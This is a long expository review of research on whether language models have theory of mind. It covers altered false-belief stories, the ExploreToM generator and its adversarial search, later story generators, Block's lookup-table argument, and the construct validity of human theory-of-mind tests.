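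Results on the altered stories don't show that older models understood transparency better, because in all four of Ullman's changes to the cat story, the right answer is where the object really is. A model that always named the real location, regardless of what the character believed, would get every altered story right and every original wrong. The older model may have leaned towards that answer, while GPT-4 leaned towards the place where the character left the object. Neither tendency is the same as tracking what the character knows, so a model passes the test only if it gets both kinds of story right.

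GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions in Adv-CSFB correctly, or 57% if a story counts only when every answer about it is right. The November 2022 model that Ullman had tested did slightly better, with 79% and 61%. Nobody could tell from the 75% that GPT-4 had failed every belief question of two types, and Ullman feared that averaging would hide failures like this. Shapira and colleagues recommend pairing hard questions with easy ones and requiring both answers to be right. Where that is hard to do, they would judge a dataset's difficulty by its lowest-scoring question type.

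GPT-4 also solved 75% of the tasks in Kosinski's revised study, which used much stricter scoring and its own true-belief controls. The matching percentages are a coincidence, but the two studies do not contradict each other. Kosinski's controls state outright what prevents the false belief, while in the two task types on which GPT-4 scored zero, the model has to infer what the character can see on entering the room.

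### What Shapira and colleagues concluded

Shapira and colleagues conclude that the models have some ability to reason about mental states, but that it is not robust and relies on "shallow heuristics", the kind of shortcut that Clever Hans used. In one story they give as evidence, Natalie puts a ring in box A and is still in the room when Michal moves it to box B. ChatGPT answered that Natalie would probably look in box A because she had not seen the move, although it had solved the harder version, in which Natalie leaves the room. It looks very much as if ChatGPT followed the familiar Sally-Anne plot instead of the story it was given.

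GPT-4 scored 87% on Kosinski's original stories but 52% on 30 stories from ToMi, in which some characters do know the truth, even with the second-order questions left out. The gap is only rough evidence that GPT-4 used a shortcut, because the ToMi stories also differ in other ways, such as their stilted wording, and a ToMi story counted as correct only if every answer about it was right.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two possible sources of the shortcuts, though they tested neither. People seldom write down the obvious, so training text rarely includes stories in which someone sees a transparent bag and knows what is in it. Developers have also trained newer models to be helpful, which may lead the models to treat every detail of a prompt as important, including a label that the character cannot read.

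They state their principle more strictly than Ullman does, saying that a model that fails even one theory-of-mind task does not have theory of mind in general. By that rule, many healthy adults would not have theory of mind either, because they also make mistakes on such tests. The finding that GPT-4's ability was not robust doesn't depend on the rule, since the model failed whole categories of question and gave similar answers when the researchers repeated the test.

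### Reruns on later models

OpenAI has since replaced the models that produced these scores. The first rerun used the same generation of models to look for the cause of the failures. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the contents stories with transparent containers from Adv-CSFB, 20 times each. GPT-3.5 was right 22% of the time and GPT-4 was right 20% of the time, close to the 18.8% both scored in the earlier study.

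The researchers then added one missing step at a time. Writing "see-through" instead of "transparent" made no difference. When they added that the character looks at the container after reading the label, GPT-4's score rose to 40%. When they added that she looks "and recognizes what is inside", GPT-4 scored 90%, but GPT-3.5 scored only 54%. With a control sentence of the same length, in which she recognizes what the label says, GPT-4 scored 27%.

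Pi and colleagues infer that GPT-4 was doing more than matching familiar text, because the added sentence didn't make the stories more like the published tests. That inference is fair, but the sentence also nearly gives the answer away. The result shows that GPT-4's difficulty was in inferring what a person knows from what they see. Researchers disagree about whether this step is part of theory of mind or an extra demand of the task.

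The closest thing to a rerun on more recent models dates from January 2026. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new stories on Ullman's principles, since the models might have trained on his. Jake finds a shoebox that is full of toys but has "nike shoes" on its label, and Adu leaves a flower that Lin moves. Most of the models they tested were reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. An answer scored 1 if both it and the explanation were correct, and 0.5 if it came close or the model corrected itself. The table averages the two questions about each story:

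| Change | Claude, reasoning on | Claude, reasoning off | GPT-5 | DeepSeek R1 | Grok-3-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transparent shoebox | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Jake cannot read (a road sign) | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| A friend has told Jake what is inside | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Jake filled and labelled the box | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Flower in transparent containers | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
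| Flower on the containers, not in them | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lin phones Adu about the move | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The models handled most of the changes that GPT-3.5 had failed. They failed two, both of types on which GPT-4 had scored zero in 2023. Claude called one story a "classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look for the flower on the chest, where he had left it, even though it was lying in plain view on a suitcase.

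That answer is easier to defend than GPT-3.5's was. In Ullman's version, John looks around the room before the question is asked, but de Haan and colleagues left that sentence out. Adu has only just come in, so a person might well say he will turn to the chest first. Because each change is tested with only one story, one such ambiguity can determine a whole row of the table.

De Haan and colleagues suspect that these two changes are not trivial, because a reader has to picture the room to notice what Adu can see. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) similarly points out that a model trained only on text has never seen a transparent bag like Ullman's. Neither explanation fits all the results. The reasoning models did well on the transparent shoebox, where the story says that anyone can see inside, so they could use that fact when the story stated it.

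Nobody appears to have published scores on either set of stories for the leading models of late 2026. Even a perfect score on Ullman's original wording would now be hard to interpret, because his eight stories and their expected answers have been public since 2023.

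## The view that generated scenarios can fill the gaps

Ullman withheld a program for generating variations because he feared that developers would train models on its output. Other researchers think developers should train models on generated variations. In their view, a model that fails when the bag is transparent has been trained and tested on too narrow a range of social situations. They propose a program that writes thousands of new scenarios, searches for those that a given model gets wrong, and supplies them for both testing and training.

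Sclar, Yu and colleagues built such a program, ExploreToM, at Meta and described it in *Explore Theory-of-Mind* (2024). They suspect that ordinary text, such as news articles, gives a model little practice in tracking how people's beliefs differ. To illustrate this, they generated 1,000 random stories from ToMi's three actions (entering a room, leaving it and moving an object). Only 13% to 32% of the stories, depending on the number of people and moves, had at least one question whose answer changed with the character it was about. In the rest, all the characters shared the same beliefs.

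The experiment shows that random plots rarely require theory of mind, but it doesn't show the same for news articles or novels. Kosinski, by contrast, assumes that training text is full of people with mistaken beliefs, but neither he nor Sclar and colleagues counted how often such people appear in it.

### How the program builds a story

A language model first generates a setting, with characters, rooms, an object, some containers and a few topics of conversation. It generates them all at once so that they fit together, whereas in ToMi objects and containers are chosen separately and the combinations are often odd.

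The plot is a sequence of actions from a fixed list. Characters can enter or leave a room, move an object to another container or room, change its state (by salting an apple, for instance), tell others about such a change, or chat about a topic. They can talk privately or to everyone in the room.

The researchers wrote the rules for each action by hand. The program keeps three records: the state of the world (ws), what each character believes about it (b₁), and what each character believes that each other character believes (b₂). An action turns one set of records into the next:

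(ws, b₁, b₂) → (ws′, b₁′, b₂′)

Suppose Beth leaves the kitchen. The rule first checks that she is there, then changes her location in ws. Everyone still in the kitchen now believes that she has left and that the others there know it. Anyone elsewhere still believes she is in the kitchen, and the people in the kitchen assume that those elsewhere still believe it.

The program reads the correct answers to its questions from these records, so the answer key does not depend on a language model's judgement. In a check of 100 questions, a human annotator agreed with the key on 99.

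A language model can then rewrite the bare list of actions as a more natural story, one action at a time. The rewriting sometimes introduces ambiguities, which make the answer key less reliable. Human agreement fell to 89% on the rewritten stories, so Sclar and colleagues used them only for training and tested models mainly on the bare lists.

### A story worked by hand

In one of the program's stories, David and Sarah enter a study room that contains a prototype model. Four actions follow. Applying the rules by hand gives these beliefs about where the prototype is:

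| Action | Real location | David thinks | Sarah thinks | Mark thinks | David thinks Sarah thinks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sarah moves the prototype to the metal cabinet | cabinet | cabinet | cabinet | no belief yet | cabinet |
| David leaves | cabinet | cabinet | cabinet | no belief yet | cabinet |
| Mark enters | cabinet | cabinet | cabinet | no belief yet | cabinet |
| Mark moves the prototype to the wooden chest | chest | cabinet | chest | chest | cabinet |

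Only the last action creates a false belief. Sarah has stayed in the room and sees Mark move the prototype. David is away, so he still thinks it is in the cabinet and that Sarah thinks so too.

GPT-4o correctly answered that David would search the cabinet and Mark the chest, but it wrongly answered that Sarah would also search the cabinet. It may have followed the familiar plot in which the person who first put the object away is later wrong about where it is.

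ExploreToM can also make the last action asymmetric. Suppose David secretly watches Mark through a window. David now thinks the prototype is in the chest. He thinks Sarah believes this too, because he saw her watching. But Sarah doesn't know he was watching, so she still thinks he believes it is in the cabinet. The program can also make someone in the room miss an action, perhaps because she is looking at her phone, while the others assume she saw it. According to Sclar and colleagues, earlier generators always assumed that people who witnessed an event knew about each other.

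### Searching for stories that a model fails

ExploreToM builds its stories with a particular model in view. It starts with a short sequence of actions, has the model answer questions about it, and then tries out continuations. To decide which partial story to extend next, it uses A*, a standard search algorithm that picks the option with the lowest value of

f(s) = g(s) + h(s)

Here s is the story so far and g(s) is the share of questions about it that the model answers correctly. A low value means the story is hard for the model. The other term, h(s), estimates how likely the story is to end up as the user wants it, for example with exactly three people and four changes to the world. The program tries out P random continuations and computes

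h(s) = α × (1 − share of continuations that meet the user's conditions)

Sclar and colleagues set P to 50 and α to 0.1. Suppose the model answers 40% of the questions about one partial story correctly, and 10 of its 50 continuations meet the conditions. Then f = 0.40 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.48. If the model answers 45% correctly on a second story, and all 50 of its continuations meet the conditions, f = 0.45 + 0 = 0.45. The search extends the second story first because its f is lower, even though the model does slightly better on it. Accuracy usually matters most, because the second term, h, is never more than 0.1.

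In a textbook use of A*, g is the distance travelled so far, and under certain conditions the algorithm is guaranteed to find the shortest route. That guarantee doesn't apply to ExploreToM, because a model's accuracy can rise again as the story grows and the program tries only a limited number of continuations (50 partial stories for each finished one in the main experiment).

The search also adds little difficulty. Sclar and colleagues compared it with generating many stories from the same actions and keeping the hardest, using the same amount of computation. The searched stories were only two percentage points harder for Llama-3.1-70B, though they were also 1.6 actions shorter on average. Most of the difficulty therefore seems to come from the list of actions and from selecting hard stories, rather than from how the program finds them.

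### What the 2024 scores measured

Sclar and colleagues tested three models of that year with nine sets of actions, each with and without asymmetric events. The table gives the percentage of first-order questions that the models answered correctly for four of the sets, first without and then with asymmetric events:

| Actions besides entering and leaving | Llama-3.1-70B | GPT-4o | Mixtral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
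| Moving an object to another container | 18 / 0 | 40 / 25 | 37 / 33 |
| Changing an object's state | 27 / 24 | 25 / 24 | 3 / 1 |
| Moving an object to another container or room | 11 / 10 | 9 / 16 | 0 / 0 |
| Talking privately about a topic | 75 / 66 | 77 / 59 | 51 / 45 |

The abstract highlights the 9% for GPT-4o and the 0% for Llama. In *Language models still can't pass complex Theory of Mind tests, Meta shows*, The Decoder reported that GPT-4o was right only 9% of the time, as if that were its overall score. The 9% is the lowest of 18 scores, and GPT-4o reached 77% with another set of actions. GPT-4o also correctly answered 61% of a random sample of 1,000 questions about the stories built to defeat it. This time, the questions included second-order ones.

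None of these figures estimates how often a model fails, because the program selected the stories for their difficulty. Suppose a model fails one story in a hundred. A search through 10,000 stories could still collect about 100 failures, and the model would score 0% on a benchmark made only of those. That score would refute a claim that the model never fails such stories, but a user couldn't infer from it how the model will do on an ordinary story.

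Selection also affects comparisons between models. GPT-4o scored 61% on the stories built against it, 68% on those built against Llama-3.1-70B, and 74% on those built against Mixtral. The stories were still hard for other models, but part of their difficulty was specific to the model the program had targeted.

Llama's failures also depended on how the story was told. On stories about moving objects between containers and rooms, without asymmetric events, its accuracy rose from 12% on the bare lists to 73% on the rewritten versions. Sclar and colleagues note that rewriting sometimes makes the characters' mental states more explicit. Some improvement is also expected when a model is retested on questions that a program picked because the model had just got them wrong.

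In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later tested other models on 1,066 questions from the published ExploreToM data. GPT-4o scored 67%, but Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model with about half a billion weights, scored 61% before any extra training. Models may therefore be able to get many of the questions right by guessing. Lu and colleagues found the answers to the yes-or-no questions so unbalanced that they left these questions out of their own training set.

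All these models are now out of date, but researchers can, in principle, rerun the search on each new model. This is one of the method's main advantages over a fixed set of stories like Ullman's.

### Following events and following minds

About half of ExploreToM's questions would have the same answer whichever character they were about, so the model only has to follow the events. Surprisingly, models did worse on these questions. GPT-4o answered 37% of them correctly, compared with 58% of the questions whose answers depend on the character. Sclar and colleagues conclude that models cannot reliably track what happens, which they need to do before they can track who knows about it.

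The search was designed to find stories that made the models fail, so it may have favoured those in which they lost track of events. But results on other benchmarks also suggest that losing track of events causes errors. In *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o translate stories into a formal list of actions, and a program computed the state of the world after each one. GPT-4o then answered the questions from the program's records. Its accuracy rose from 61% to 88% on MMToM-QA, a benchmark about people's beliefs and goals in household scenes, and from 42% to 89% on MuMA-ToM, which involves several people.

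Yi and colleagues take this to mean that such benchmarks mainly test whether a model can parse a story and track events, rather than whether it can reason about beliefs. However, the program also recorded which objects each character had seen and which remarks each had heard, and psychologists count some of that work as theory of mind. The researchers also inspected 40 of the remaining errors. In 27 of them, the records were correct but GPT-4o still reasoned wrongly about the character.

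### Training on the generated stories

To test whether the stories could also improve a model, Sclar and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with about 8 billion weights, on 79,700 examples. Its score rose from 68% to 95% on ToMi, from 30% to 59% on Hi-ToM, and from 75% to 81% on BigToM, but fell from 69% to 67% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and problem solving.

Another experiment tests more directly whether the right data was missing. The researchers trained five copies of the model on the same number of examples, but varied the share of stories that required the reader to track each character's beliefs separately. A large share of these stories was crucial to doing well on ToMi. The amount of data can't explain this effect, because it was the same for all five copies.

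The gain on ToMi is still weak evidence of a general ability, since all of ToMi's actions are also on ExploreToM's list. On FANToM, whose long conversations resemble the training stories least, the score stayed near zero (0.3% before training and 0.2% after). Sclar and colleagues attribute this to length, because some FANToM items exceed 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and they had trained the model on texts of at most 300. Even the gain on Hi-ToM may not be typical, because when Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) trained other models on ExploreToM's data in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, the models' Hi-ToM scores fell.

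### Actions that nobody wrote down

Sclar and colleagues acknowledge that they had to program every kind of action by hand, and that this limits how many kinds the program can include. The program can combine these actions into far more plots than anyone could run, but it cannot produce an event whose rules nobody has written.

ExploreToM can produce something close to two of Ullman's four changes to the cat story, because it can have one character tell another where something is, and its questions cover everyone, including the person who moved the object. Ullman's other two changes were to make the containers transparent and to put the cat on top of them. ExploreToM prompts the language model for opaque containers, and its rules don't cover what someone would notice through glass or on top of a box. It would therefore miss these two kinds of change, on which GPT-4 scored zero in 2023, unless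 somebody had already thought of adding them.

Sclar and colleagues reply that many actions are equivalent when tracking beliefs. Peeling an apple and covering it in chocolate both visibly change it, and the same people witness the change. Poisoning an apple is like moving it from a drawer to a fridge, since someone who was away would have no reason to suspect either. Once the researchers write one rule for visible changes and another for invisible ones, a language model can suggest any number of examples.

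Yi and colleagues' results give this reply some support. They needed only seven actions (move, open, close, grab, drop, ask and tell) to represent the stories in MMToM-QA, MuMA-ToM and FANToM. But these are existing benchmarks, and they may share these actions only because their makers thought of similar situations. Sclar and colleagues leave out emotions and desires, and their characters don't necessarily act to achieve goals.

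A more basic weakness of the reply is that a model may do worse on one of two equivalent actions, even though the program can use the same rule to compute the correct answer for both. A model trained on the usual story about a poisoned apple might get it right and fail on the fridge. Ullman's stray space changed GPT-3.5's answer without changing the story. Using one rule for equivalent actions makes it easier to produce a reliable answer key, but researchers still have to test whether a model treats equivalent stories alike.

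### Generators from 2025 and 2026

Some newer programs extend the list of actions. *OSCToM* (Srishty, Sakkhi and colleagues, 2026) adds lies, double bluffs and one-way mirrors, and goes up to fourth-order beliefs. It also replaces A* with a generator trained by reinforcement learning. Small models estimate each story's difficulty and supply the reward, which is much faster than querying a large model. Srishty and colleagues warn that the generator could learn to write stories that merely look complicated.

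They report that an 8-billion-parameter model trained on these stories scored 76% on FANToM, compared with 0.2% for the model trained on ExploreToM. The two figures can't have come from the same scoring method, because a Llama model of the same size without this training scores 66% in their table. The fair comparison is with that Llama model, which puts the gain at about ten points. On Hi-ToM, the trained model scored 65%, slightly below the 68% for the model without this training.

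*Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem* (2026) tests whether a model can say what a character believed before and after a conversation changed her mind, and when the change happened.

Other researchers have used an AI agent to do much of the writing. In *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent designed tasks in which several models, each with private information, have to cooperate in a simulated household. The system tests each task with all the private information revealed and discards the task if the models still fail, since missing information can't explain that failure. It also gives the agent earlier tasks as examples, most of which current models have failed.

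The agent produced the benchmark's standard and hard halves in the same way, except that failed tasks made up 80% of its examples for the standard half and 90% for the hard half. Gemini-Pro completed 39% of its attempts in the standard half and 7% in the hard half. As with ExploreToM, the scores depend heavily on how strongly the generator was steered toward failures. The agent can combine constraints such as locked-off rooms and limited messages in new ways, but it still picks them from a list that people wrote.

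*Language Models Might Not Understand You* (Getachew and Saparov, 2025) presents StorySim, a program that generates test stories. The user specifies a few key events, such as Bob seeing Alice go into a room that she later leaves without his knowledge, and the program fills in the rest at random, usually to a length of 100 events. Because StorySim does not search for failures, its scores estimate how often a model fails, but only on stories with the specified pattern. Twelve students averaged 96% on first-order questions about such stories.

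GPT-4 answered every question correctly when a five-event story followed the Sally-Anne plot, but only 75% when the events were random. On second-order questions about the long stories, GPT-4 and GPT-5.4, released in 2026, differed by only 9%.

Getachew and Saparov also asked for the same facts without mentioning beliefs. Instead of "Where does Bob think Charlie thinks Alice is?", they asked where Alice went when Bob and Charlie were in the same room as her. The models did much better on this version, whereas in ExploreToM they had done worse on questions that only required following events. The two results need not conflict. ExploreToM selected stories that the models failed, and StorySim's easier question identifies the relevant event, which the model would otherwise have to work out from what Bob and Charlie saw.

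## The view that the capacity must be defined before it can be tested

A program can generate any number of stories, but researchers still have to decide which ones test theory of mind. Sclar and colleagues, for example, left out emotions and desires, and Yi and colleagues treated some of what psychologists call theory of mind as mere event-tracking. Hu and colleagues expect such disputes to continue as long as researchers disagree about what it means for a model to "have" the capacity. They compare the field to a game of "Whac-a-Model", in which developers keep releasing models and researchers keep hitting them with new tests, but the results don't converge.

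### Matching answers and matching computations

Someone who watches a person act usually draws a conclusion about that person's mind. Hu and colleagues write A for the action, M for the mental state that people infer from it, and f for the process that takes them from A to M. A language model that reads about the same action gives its own answer, M′, by its own process, f′. Researchers can then hold the model to either of two standards:

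| Standard | Question | What the model must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour-matching | Is M′ = M? | Give the answers people give |
| Computation-matching | Is f′ = f? | Reach those answers by the same kind of process |

When some researchers say that a model has theory of mind, they mean something stronger than computation-matching. They mean that the shared process works like a theory, in that it uses a general account of how beliefs and desires lead to actions to infer which beliefs and desires explain what somebody did.

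Hu and colleagues favour computation-matching, and they think the distinction explains why earlier studies seem to contradict each other. Most of the favourable studies showed that models give the same answers as people, while most of the unfavourable ones used altered stories to show that models don't reach those answers the way people do, and both findings can be true of the same model.

This makes the dispute look more like a misunderstanding than it was. GPT-3.5's answer about the transparent bag also failed to match the expected behaviour, since the right answer was "popcorn". Kosinski had a reason for judging the model by its behaviour rather than by the process inside it. He argued that behaviour is the only evidence anyone has about other minds, so he and Ullman would still disagree after agreeing on the terms.

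The robot that touches its forehead whenever it sees a red dot helps only a little here, because it matches a child's behaviour on just one item. If the experimenter put the dot on somebody else's forehead, the robot would still touch its own, so a second item would expose it. The robot shows that a short test cannot separate the two standards. Showing that they can give different results on a test of any length requires a machine that always gives the right answer.

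### A machine that looks up its replies

In his 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block argued against a definition of intelligence inspired by the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Under the definition, a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, including those the judge never thought of making.

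Block imagines programmers who list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party's replies are sensible. The list is enormous but finite, because a person can type only so many strings of letters in an hour. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might give the answers that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge then types C, the machine finds a conversation that begins with A, B and C and prints its fourth sentence.

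The machine never gives a foolish reply, yet Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking. If the judge told it the Sally-Anne story with glass containers, it would answer correctly, because the programmers would have thought of that conversation too. M′ would equal M for every story that fits into an hour, but f′ would still be only a search through a list.

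Nobody could build the machine as described. Block supposes there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains about a hundred of them. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that his argument only requires the machine to be logically possible, because he is refuting a claim about what intelligence is.

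That reply also works against anyone who *defines* theory of mind as giving the right answers. But it has much less bearing on actual language models, because no model can store 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. One that did well on a very wide range of new stories would have to be doing something other than looking up answers. Block mentions a more realistic machine that has a smaller store of conversations and some tricks, such as picking out key words. A language model that relies on shortcuts would resemble that machine more closely.

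Someone could also save the definition by requiring that the system not rely on a search that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block points out that this abandons the original idea because it sets a condition on what happens inside the system, so anyone who dismisses his machine for being impossibly large has begun to care about f′.

### Why Hu and colleagues do not want a longer list of tests

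People use theory of mind to teach, persuade, cooperate, judge blame and understand jokes. Hu and colleagues argue that there will likely never be an evaluation for every behaviour it makes possible. They compare trying to cover them all to cataloguing every multiplication problem instead of studying the method of multiplication. They would prefer researchers to state which computation they are looking for and then write items that test it.

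Proponents of this view concede that any evaluation has to measure behaviour in some sense, so a test of computation also consists of finitely many questions. Defining the computation first helps the tester choose those questions. Someone who knows long multiplication knows that it involves carrying digits and lining up partial products, and that a zero in the middle of a number often causes mistakes. A few problems can cover all of these. A tester who didn't know the method would have no particular reason to include 203 × 261 as well as 213 × 261.

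This only helps if researchers know the human method, and people don't always multiply the same way. Hu and colleagues note that people sometimes use a lookup table too. Most adults remember 7 × 8 but calculate 213 × 261, so even in arithmetic, f is a mixture of lookup and calculation.

### Three accounts of what people do

Psychologists have proposed at least three accounts of the capacity for social reasoning. In the classic account, people have a folk theory that others act to get what they want, given what they believe. The term "theory of mind" fits this account best, and *At the heart of human communication* notes that some theorists object to the term partly for that reason.

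The Bayesian version of this account treats the inference as a calculation. If m is the mental state in question, a is the action, and n stands for whatever the observer already knows about the person's mind, then

P(m | a, n) ∝ P(a | m, n) × P(m)

A mental state becomes more probable if it would have made the action likely and if it was plausible to begin with. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) includes an example. Jason is standing next to a closed box, about fifty steps from a covered basket. He likes oranges, dislikes apples and thinks there are oranges in the basket. He walks to the basket. What does he think is in the box?

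Suppose the observer starts by giving a probability of 1/3 to each of three answers: only apples, only oranges, or both. She expects Jason to cross the room with a probability of 0.9 if he thinks the box has only apples in it, and 0.05 otherwise. After he crosses the room, the probability that he thinks the box holds only apples is

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 0.9

The equal starting probabilities cancel out. Hu and colleagues call this kind of inference inverse planning, because the observer works back from the action to the beliefs and desires that would have led to it.

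In the second account, the observer simulates Jason. She imagines being in his place, with his beliefs and tastes, and uses her own decision-making to see what she would do. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, considers it wasteful for a mind to store a great many theories about other people. Simulation avoids that but works well only if other people's minds are similar to the observer's.

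According to the third account, people read mental states more directly from visible features, such as where someone is looking or how they move. They may do so without reasoning about beliefs and desires.

An adult who answers the Sally-Anne question correctly could be doing any of these things. A tester who wanted to know whether a model shares the human process would therefore need other items, and the choice would depend on the account:

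| Account | What the tester would vary | A mistake that would be revealing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Folk theory | Beliefs, desires and costs, one at a time | The model predicts that Jason will cross the room if he thinks the box holds apples, but can't infer that belief when he crosses |
| Simulation | How much the character's tastes and knowledge differ from the reader's own | The model predicts what it would choose itself |
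| Direct reading of cues | Gaze, movement or tone of voice, with the events unchanged | The model misjudges the character when the cues are missing, although the story says what she knows |

The third row is hard to test with short written stories, which usually state what the characters know and leave out how they look.

The definitions that researchers have proposed for machines also differ. Muchovej and colleagues define theory of mind as a theory that links mental states to behaviour. Cuzzolin, who says that nobody had given a rigorous formal definition before his, starts from principles about learning, including that the system must keep updating its models of other agents from experience and that it should use its own thinking to simulate agents about whom it has no evidence.

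A strict reading of the first of these principles might exclude any language model whose weights stay fixed after training, however well it answers. But Hu and colleagues recommend testing such frozen models, so that nobody mistakes later training on the test items for progress. Cuzzolin's principle might still allow a frozen model that learns about somebody during a conversation, but it does not specify how much updating is enough.

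### What the human tests measure

The uncertainty also affects the tests that psychologists give to people. The review of 220 measures for children sorted them into a taxonomy called ATOMS (Abilities in Theory of Mind Space). Wang and colleagues list its seven categories as emotions, desires, intentions, percepts (what someone can see or hear), knowledge, beliefs, and the understanding of non-literal communication. The reviewers divided these into 39 abilities.

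Another review, of 127 measures, arrived at four categories instead by separating thoughts from feelings and one's own mental states from those of others. Only four of the measures covered all four categories. A benchmark with questions on each of the seven ATOMS categories could still leave out a model's understanding of its own states, so whether it is comprehensive depends on the scheme. Both schemes began from tests that psychologists had already written, so neither can reveal an ability that no one had tested.

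Quesque and Rossetti (2020), in *What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?*, concluded that most of the classic theory-of-mind tests do not require the participant to represent another person's mental state. The Transmitter reports that Quesque had spent years sorting out how researchers used terms like "mentalizing" and "empathy". He told the magazine, "I thought it was impossible to conduct nice research with such a mess."

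Quesque and Rossetti's two criteria, as *The impact of state and trait general and social anxiety* summarises them, are that the participant must attribute a mental state to somebody else and must keep it distinct from her own. False-belief tasks meet both, and according to *The theory of mind construct in adulthood*, so do the strange stories about lies, jokes and pretence. The test that uses photographs of eyes does not, and neither does a test with animated shapes, because people can do well on them by recognising and categorising what they see. The criticism therefore mostly does not apply to the stories used by Kosinski and Ullman, at least as tests for people. A researcher who accepts the direct-reading account might object to the rejection of the eyes test, since on that account recognising a look could be part of how theory of mind works.

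If all these tests measured a single capacity, people who do well on one should tend to do well on the others. Warnell and Redcay (2019), in *Minimal coherence among varied theory of mind measures in childhood and adulthood*, gave a varied set of tests to preschoolers, school-aged children and adults. The measures were not related in any of the three groups, according to *Lab Paper Accepted!*, a summary from Warnell's laboratory at Texas State University. Osterhaus, Kristen-Antonow and colleagues, in *Advanced scaling and modeling of children's theory of mind competencies*, report that the children's performance in that study on a combined set of false-belief tasks had no significant association with understanding hidden emotions, or with scores on the eyes and faux pas tests.

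Weak correlations do not prove that the abilities are separate, because they can also come from unreliable tests. The correlation that researchers observe between two tests is roughly

r(observed) = r(true) × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

If each test has a reliability of 0.5, two tests of the same capacity will correlate at only 0.5. Unreliability is a realistic explanation here, since Wang and colleagues cite a study that found poor internal consistency, a common measure of reliability, in second-order false-belief tests and in the strange stories.

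Some theory-of-mind tests do correlate, though perhaps for the wrong reason. *Predictive context biases binocular rivalry in children and adults*, a study of visual perception, also gave its 54 adults and 35 children the eyes test and the strange stories. The stories came with control items about physical events, which require no understanding of minds. These were the correlations with the eyes test:

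| Compared with the eyes test | Correlation | Shared variation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stories about mental states | 0.42 | 18% |
| Stories about physical events | 0.35 | 12% |

The last column is the square of the correlation. People's scores on the eyes test correlated almost as strongly with their understanding of physical events as with their understanding of mental states. Some ability that both kinds of story require, such as careful reading or general reasoning, may explain much of the connection. Navarro (2022), in *What is theory of mind?*, cites research suggesting that theory-of-mind tasks do not measure a single ability and may be related to general cognitive ability. Age may also have raised the correlations, because the sample combined children with adults and the adults did better on the eyes test.

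Another possible answer is that the tests measure different parts of one broad capacity. *Is there really no Theory of Mind deficit in autism?*, an essay defending the tests, argues this about their use with autistic people. If so, a lack of agreement between the tests need not make any of them invalid, but it does mean that a score on one part reveals little about the others. Dowker and Frye (2025), in *Theory of mind in relation to other cognitive abilities, volume II*, report that researchers still disagree over whether theory of mind is a single thing.

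None of these correlations comes from language models. Abilities that are separate in people might go together in models, or the reverse. Hu and colleagues suggest testing this, for instance by checking whether models that understand irony also do better on false-belief tests, and comparing the pattern with the one in people.

### Construct validity

Psychologists call a property that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety or intelligence, a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct it is said to measure. The first test of a construct cannot be checked against a trusted instrument, as a new thermometer can, because no such instrument exists. In their classic 1955 paper on construct validity, the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed stating how the construct should relate to things people can observe, and then testing those predictions.

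One prediction about theory of mind is that scores rise in the preschool years, and Wellman and colleagues found this rise for false beliefs. A second is that scores on different tests go together, but Warnell and Redcay's results cast doubt on this. A third is that scores depend much less on understanding physical events. The eyes test fits this third prediction poorly.

An incomplete theory makes it hard to say which situations a test should sample. A test based on ATOMS would include jokes, and one based on the scheme that separates self from others would include remembering one's own earlier belief. Until researchers agree on what to include, a benchmark's average score will depend on which situations its makers happened to choose.

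It can also leave the answer key open to dispute. An observer who assumes that people avoid unnecessary effort will conclude that Jason thinks the box contains only apples. But if people also often act from curiosity or habit, he may have wanted to look in the basket, and the question has no single right answer. The faux pas test had a similar problem, because whether GPT-4's cautious replies about the curtains were mistakes depends on how much a competent reader should infer beyond what the text says.

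Success on one task supports a prediction about another only if there is some reason to think that both use the same ability. The fact that both are called theory-of-mind tasks is a weak reason if researchers don't agree on which tasks belong in that category and people's scores on those tasks barely correlate with each other.

### Tests built from a stated theory

Hu and colleagues point to two benchmarks whose makers began with a theory of the computation. One is AGENT (2021), a set of animated scenes based on the idea that people expect others to pursue goals efficiently. It tests whether a model understands preferences between goals, efficient action, obstacles the viewer can't see, and the trade-off between effort and reward.

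AGENT also uses different kinds of scenes for training and testing. During training, a model may see characters save effort by crossing a bridge instead of walking around a pit. In the test, the efficient route goes through a hole in a barrier. A model that has learned only that characters cross bridges will fail, but one that has learned something about efficiency can pass. It could still pass by learning that characters take the shortest open route to an object, without understanding that they want the object.

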